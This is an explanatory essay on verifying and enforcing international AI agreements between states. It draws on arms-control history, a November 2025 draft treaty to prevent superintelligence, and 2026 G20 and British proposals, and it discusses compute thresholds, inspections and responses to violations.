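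Suppose an agreement is worth 10 to a state, a secret program costs 1 and has a 10% chance of success, and success is worth 60. Monitors then need at least a 44% chance of detecting the program to deter it. If success is worth 100, they need 89%. Suppose also that any access good enough for a detection rate above 70% would expose the host's defenses. The two sides can settle on access that gives a detection rate between 44% and 70% if success is worth 60, but no level of access works if it is worth 100, even though both sides would prefer an agreement to an arms race.

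The numbers are illustrative, but the second case is the worrying one for AI because some governments may expect an enormous gain from being first. The model may also be too optimistic about AI, since a government could use a secret AI system for research or hacking without announcing it, so success would not necessarily end the deal.

#### Palaces, battleships and missile factories

In Coe and Vaynman's most striking case, Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programs by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that concealed the programs and protected him. He had reason to worry, since the United States was trying to overthrow him and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons.

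Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could keep track of them. Checking armies and aircraft factories would have required inspections. Britain resisted these partly because they would show what its navy minister called the "bareness of the cupboard," meaning how few military supplies it had.

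Satellites avoid the problem because they provide evidence without requiring a country to let anyone in. Coe and Vaynman credit them with making the 1972 limits on missile launchers possible after a similar American proposal had failed in 1964. Satellites could also make a limit on very large data centers possible, but not a limit on training.

The theory is harder to test than these cases suggest, because Coe and Vaynman judge the risk of inspections largely by what leaders believed at the time. Soviet leaders accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles after deciding that their generals had been hiding bureaucratic waste and incompetence more than military secrets. Gorbachev's wish for better relations could explain both that conclusion and the treaty. Fear of spying was also only one of the obstacles in the 1963 dispute over nuclear test inspections.

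### An agreement to give warning

Daley applies this argument to an imagined agreement between the United States and China. Each country would have to declare any training run above a set size before it began and let monitors follow it, but the agreement would not cap AI development. National laws would require AI developers, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to keep records that nobody could alter unnoticed. A jointly run office would compare the records with lists of chips and other evidence, and could ask for access if they didn't match. The two governments would agree in advance on what counted as a serious breach and on the consequences.

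This agreement would work only if both governments valued warning of the other's progress more than secrecy about their own. Daley thinks that is plausible if both expect to keep developing AI and neither expects a small lead to become a permanent monopoly. Both would also have to think they would lose more in an emergency effort to catch up after a surprise than they could gain by concealment. If a large lead in AI is decisive, the leader would have no reason to give the country behind the warning it wants.

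Daley's main claim is that fixing one verification problem can make another worse. Giving inspectors more access raises their confidence but exposes more secrets, while restricting access to protect those secrets leaves more doubt, which domestic opponents of the agreement can use to demand further access. Better AI analysis worsens the problem by extracting more information from the same records. For example, power readings that now show only that a site is busy might one day reveal how a developer trains its models, and a country that had accepted power meters might then want them removed.

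No AI agreement exists in which to observe this cycle, so the claim rests on reasoning and on the history of arms control. An exception in that history comes from the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. American engineers devised a sensor for a Soviet factory gate that would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones, which made inspection safer for the Soviet Union.

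### Limiting what inspectors learn

One approach in proposals for AI agreements is managed access, in which the host controls what inspectors see. Under START I, for example, inspectors counted warheads that were covered. Under the November 2025 draft agreement, inspectors could read a developer's code and data at the training site. A log would record what they looked at, and they could not take away storage devices. Military and other sensitive sites could have more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors.

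Daley also discusses chips that would use cryptography to prove how their owner had used them without revealing the training method. The hardware checks described earlier could eventually do something similar, but they are not ready to withstand a determined government. Checking AI training is also harder than checking missiles at the factory, where the sensor only had to recognize one known type. Developers keep changing how they train models, so a check designed for current methods may miss new ones.

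The drawback of special treatment for sensitive sites is that a government that wanted to cheat would probably do so at one of them. Coe and Vaynman defend a similar compromise in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which provided close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. They argue that Iran would have found full access too dangerous, and that partial access can be enough. Partial access was easier to accept in Iran's case because a bomb needs nuclear material, which inspectors could track at the other sites. Chips could play the same role in an AI agreement if inspectors counted them all before any reached a military base.

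Another option is a neutral inspector that would have full access but report only whether each side was complying. Both governments would have to trust it to report violations and to keep out spies, and the inspections in Iraq show how they could lose that trust.

### Finding a violation in time

Under the draft agreement, a government accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. If the agreement's governing council then ordered an inspection, the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. Confirming a violation would take about six days, plus the time the council needed to decide. A government with strong evidence could ask for an inspection at once.

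The table assumes six days to confirm a violation and another 30 to stop it, for example by threatening sanctions. It allows 30 days to detect a forbidden training run and six months to recognize an undeclared data center, because a building in early construction could be almost anything. The run times use the draft's assumption that chips use 8-bit numbers at half their top speed, which makes the chips about two and a half times as fast as in the earlier examples.

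| Violation | Time to complete it | When others could stop it | Margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Building a hyperscale data center | 18 months | After 7 months | 11 months early |
| Training run of 10^27 FLOP on 100,000 H100s | 117 days | After 66 days | 51 days early |
| Training run of 10^25 FLOP on 10,000 H100s | 12 days | After 66 days | 54 days late |
| Training run of 10^24 FLOP on 10,000 H100s | 1.2 days | After 66 days | 65 days late |

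Thirty days is optimistic, judging by past cases. The Soviet Union took nearly seven years to start dismantling the Krasnoyarsk radar, and illegal CFC-11 emissions took a year or two to fall after scientists published their evidence. If stopping a violation took a year, even the data center in the table would be ready to open by then.

Acting late is also worse with AI than with a radar. Others can demand that a radar's owner dismantle it, but a developer may already have copied a finished model. Copying a 2-terabyte model over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about four and a half hours. Closing the data center afterward would prevent more training there but would not remove the copies.

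An agreement can give monitors more time to respond by restricting an earlier step. If it bans large groups of chips outside declared sites, monitors can act when they find the chips, even if no one has started training. At declared sites, inspectors can require approval before a training run begins. Satellites are most useful during construction, the earliest step, which leaves months to respond.

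These measures don't prevent a government from expelling the inspectors and training openly, a danger the draft agreement acknowledges. With 100,000 H100s, such a government could pass 10^24 FLOP in less than three hours. If governments instead destroyed their AI chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more, but everyone would lose the permitted uses of AI that depend on those chips.

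### What follows detection

In January 1961 the American strategist Fred Iklé asked in *Foreign Affairs*, "after detection—what?" Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question*, calls this the fundamental question about compliance with arms control. Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, had argued that the risk of detection won't deter a government unless it fears consequences that outweigh its gains. He considered four kinds of consequence:

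- a reaction by world opinion
- a political response from the injured country
- military measures to put that country where it would have been without the agreement
- measures that go further

The third would be especially difficult with AI. The injured country could restart its own training, but it would have lost the time it spent complying. The draft agreement estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. On that estimate, a violation that went unnoticed for six months could erase the American lead if China committed it, or roughly double the lead if the United States did.

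#### Who could punish a violator?

Brazil could punish people for clearing forest because they and their property were on its territory. Inspectors could seize a tractor even when fines went unpaid. Governments have the same power over AI companies on their territory, and a national law could let them close a data center or prosecute its managers. This would be the fastest response to a company that broke the rules on its own. It would fail if the government was running the project that broke the rules or wanted it to succeed.

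The European Union is using its power as a buyer to impose methane rules on foreign gas producers. In AI, suppliers have more influence because few companies make advanced chips or the machines that produce them. The United States already restricts exports of both. But a country cut off from new chips can keep using its old ones for several years, and China is building its own chip industry. According to the draft agreement, smugglers have also brought an estimated 100,000 to 1 million H100s into China. At the speeds in the table, a single project with just 100,000 of them could reach 10^27 FLOP in about four months.

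Washington pressed Moscow over Krasnoyarsk by refusing to conclude a new arms treaty that Gorbachev wanted. Under an AI agreement, a threat to leave would deter a government only if that government preferred shared limits to an open race. A government that thought it was about to gain a decisive lead might welcome the end of the agreement.

For now, governments can act against domestic companies where their laws allow it, and against some foreign projects by withholding chips. Neither measure would quickly stop a secret project run by the United States or China.

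### The November 2025 draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* answers Iklé's question more directly than the other proposals, since it allows military force as a last resort. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, proposed the agreement to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than people at every mental task. The institute thinks such an AI could cause human extinction and that a pause in its development might have to last decades.

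#### Limits on training and chips

The draft sets limits for both new models and further training of old ones.

| Training run | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it in writing |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Forbidden |

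The upper limit is low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about three times the computing it allows, and 50 to 100 models had exceeded the limit by mid-2025. People could keep using those models.

Each country would have 120 days to move every group of chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents into a declared site. It would update its list of these chips at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any. Monitors would follow new chips from the factory to the data center. The draft also bans research that would allow powerful models to be trained with much less compute. If training efficiency kept tripling every year, a run of 10^24 FLOP three years from now could match one that takes 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP today.

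The draft rates overhead surveillance as very useful in a country's own search for clusters of 10,000 H100s or more, and as somewhat useful for clusters of 1,000. It doesn't rely on satellites to find clusters of 100, although a cluster that size could reach the upper limit in about four months.

#### Who would monitor and decide

An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members, and both would have to consent to its decisions. A technical body would keep the chip lists, coordinate inspections and approve training methods. In an emergency, its director could change the limits for 30 days without waiting for the council. The United States and China would also run their own verification efforts, and the technical body would have to give them everything it learned.

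The draft copies the ABM Treaty's rule on national technical means, including its bans on interference and deliberate concealment, but adds "cyber" methods to the protected means. If China were gathering evidence through a security flaw in an American data center, repairing the flaw might count as interference. The rule protects only methods consistent with international law, and governments could easily disagree about which cyber methods those are. The concealment rule also lacks the 1972 treaty's exception for existing construction practices, so governments would have to agree on which roofs and walls count as ordinary construction rather than concealment.

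#### Responses to a violation

If the council found a violation, it could require closer monitoring, demand that the country give up chips, or call for sanctions. The draft also allows "Protective Actions," which include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and bombing data centers. A country could take them on its own, against members or nonmembers, if it had credible evidence of a serious violation. Unless time was short, it would have to try other measures first. It would also have to explain its purpose publicly and stop once the threat had ended. The other members would agree not to retaliate.

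A country could leave the agreement with 12 months' notice, but it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters first. Even after leaving, it could face Protective Actions if it tried to build superintelligence.

#### Objections

China and the United States, the two most powerful members, could each block surprise inspections of their own sites, because these inspections need the council's consent. Each country could still use its own intelligence agencies, and a refusal would itself look suspicious, but the inspection was supposed to settle such suspicions. An agreement could avoid this problem by letting an inspection go ahead unless most members voted to stop it, though the council would need more than two members.

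The draft's threat of force also looks weakest against nuclear powers such as China, where it is most needed. Its examples are attacks on Iran and Iraq, neither of which had nuclear weapons. An American strike on a Chinese data center could start a nuclear war, whatever China had promised about retaliation. One example is the 1998 bombing of Iraq, after the country had resisted inspections. By Coe and Vaynman's account, Iraq had already suspended its weapons programs, so the bombing also shows the risk of attacking a country because its refusal to cooperate looks like guilt.

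A false alarm could be just as dangerous, because the draft assumes that any unauthorized training run above its limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. A cluster of 100 H100s, too small to identify by satellite, could be enough for such a run. The draft requires force to be necessary and proportionate, which gives some protection, but the country using force would be the first to judge whether it is. The council would review the attack afterward, and since it needs a consensus, the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

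Critics could also object to how much control the agreement would give governments over research and computing. The institute acknowledges that governments could abuse these powers, but replies that a company or government that controlled a superintelligence would have far more power, with fewer checks. That reply is persuasive only if superintelligence is a realistic prospect and the agreement would prevent it.

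The institute accepts that the political will for its plan doesn't exist. It describes a slower route in which the United States and China would start with a joint declaration. They would then tell each other where their data centers are and give notice of large training runs, a step that resembles Daley's agreement. Limits and inspections would come later. Nuclear verification also grew from weaker systems, but it took decades, and during that time each side usually knew roughly how many missiles the other had.

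### What governments have proposed

At the G20 summit in Johannesburg in November 2025, Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi called for a global compact on AI and said important systems should be "auditable." Deccan Herald reported that the American government had already rejected central control of AI by international bodies.

The G20 did adopt a text the next year, but that text, *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), issued in North Carolina on September 2, promotes the use of AI to raise productivity and growth. The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) reports that China and Russia backed it. The members favored existing regulators over new ones, according to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026). A companion document from the G20 (2026) leaves companies, universities and researchers to support the objectives voluntarily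 and offers governments no basis for inspecting each other's data centers.

Britain wants to go further. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reported in September that the prime minister hoped to broker a global agreement when Britain takes over the G20 in 2027. On November 30 Burnham named it the "Manchester Compact." In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he calls for agreement on four points:

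- People can control AI, and can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

This is a plan for negotiations, and there is no treaty text yet. The Prime Minister's Office did not propose a limit on chips, data centers or training runs, so satellites would have nothing specific to check. The third point provides for some verification, in which experts would check companies, but it does not provide for governments to check each other. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, was due to publish details of possible international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

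The plan also does not mention penalties. Britain could punish companies on its own territory, but Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law. An agreement may be hard to reach by the end of Britain's presidency. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of Politico's reporting, cites American reservations, Chinese ambitions and a very tight schedule.

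Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries, so the institute could be a candidate for the neutral inspector that Coe and Vaynman describe. It already works with leading developers. But it belongs to the government of a close American ally, so China would have to trust it not to pass on what it learned inside Chinese companies.
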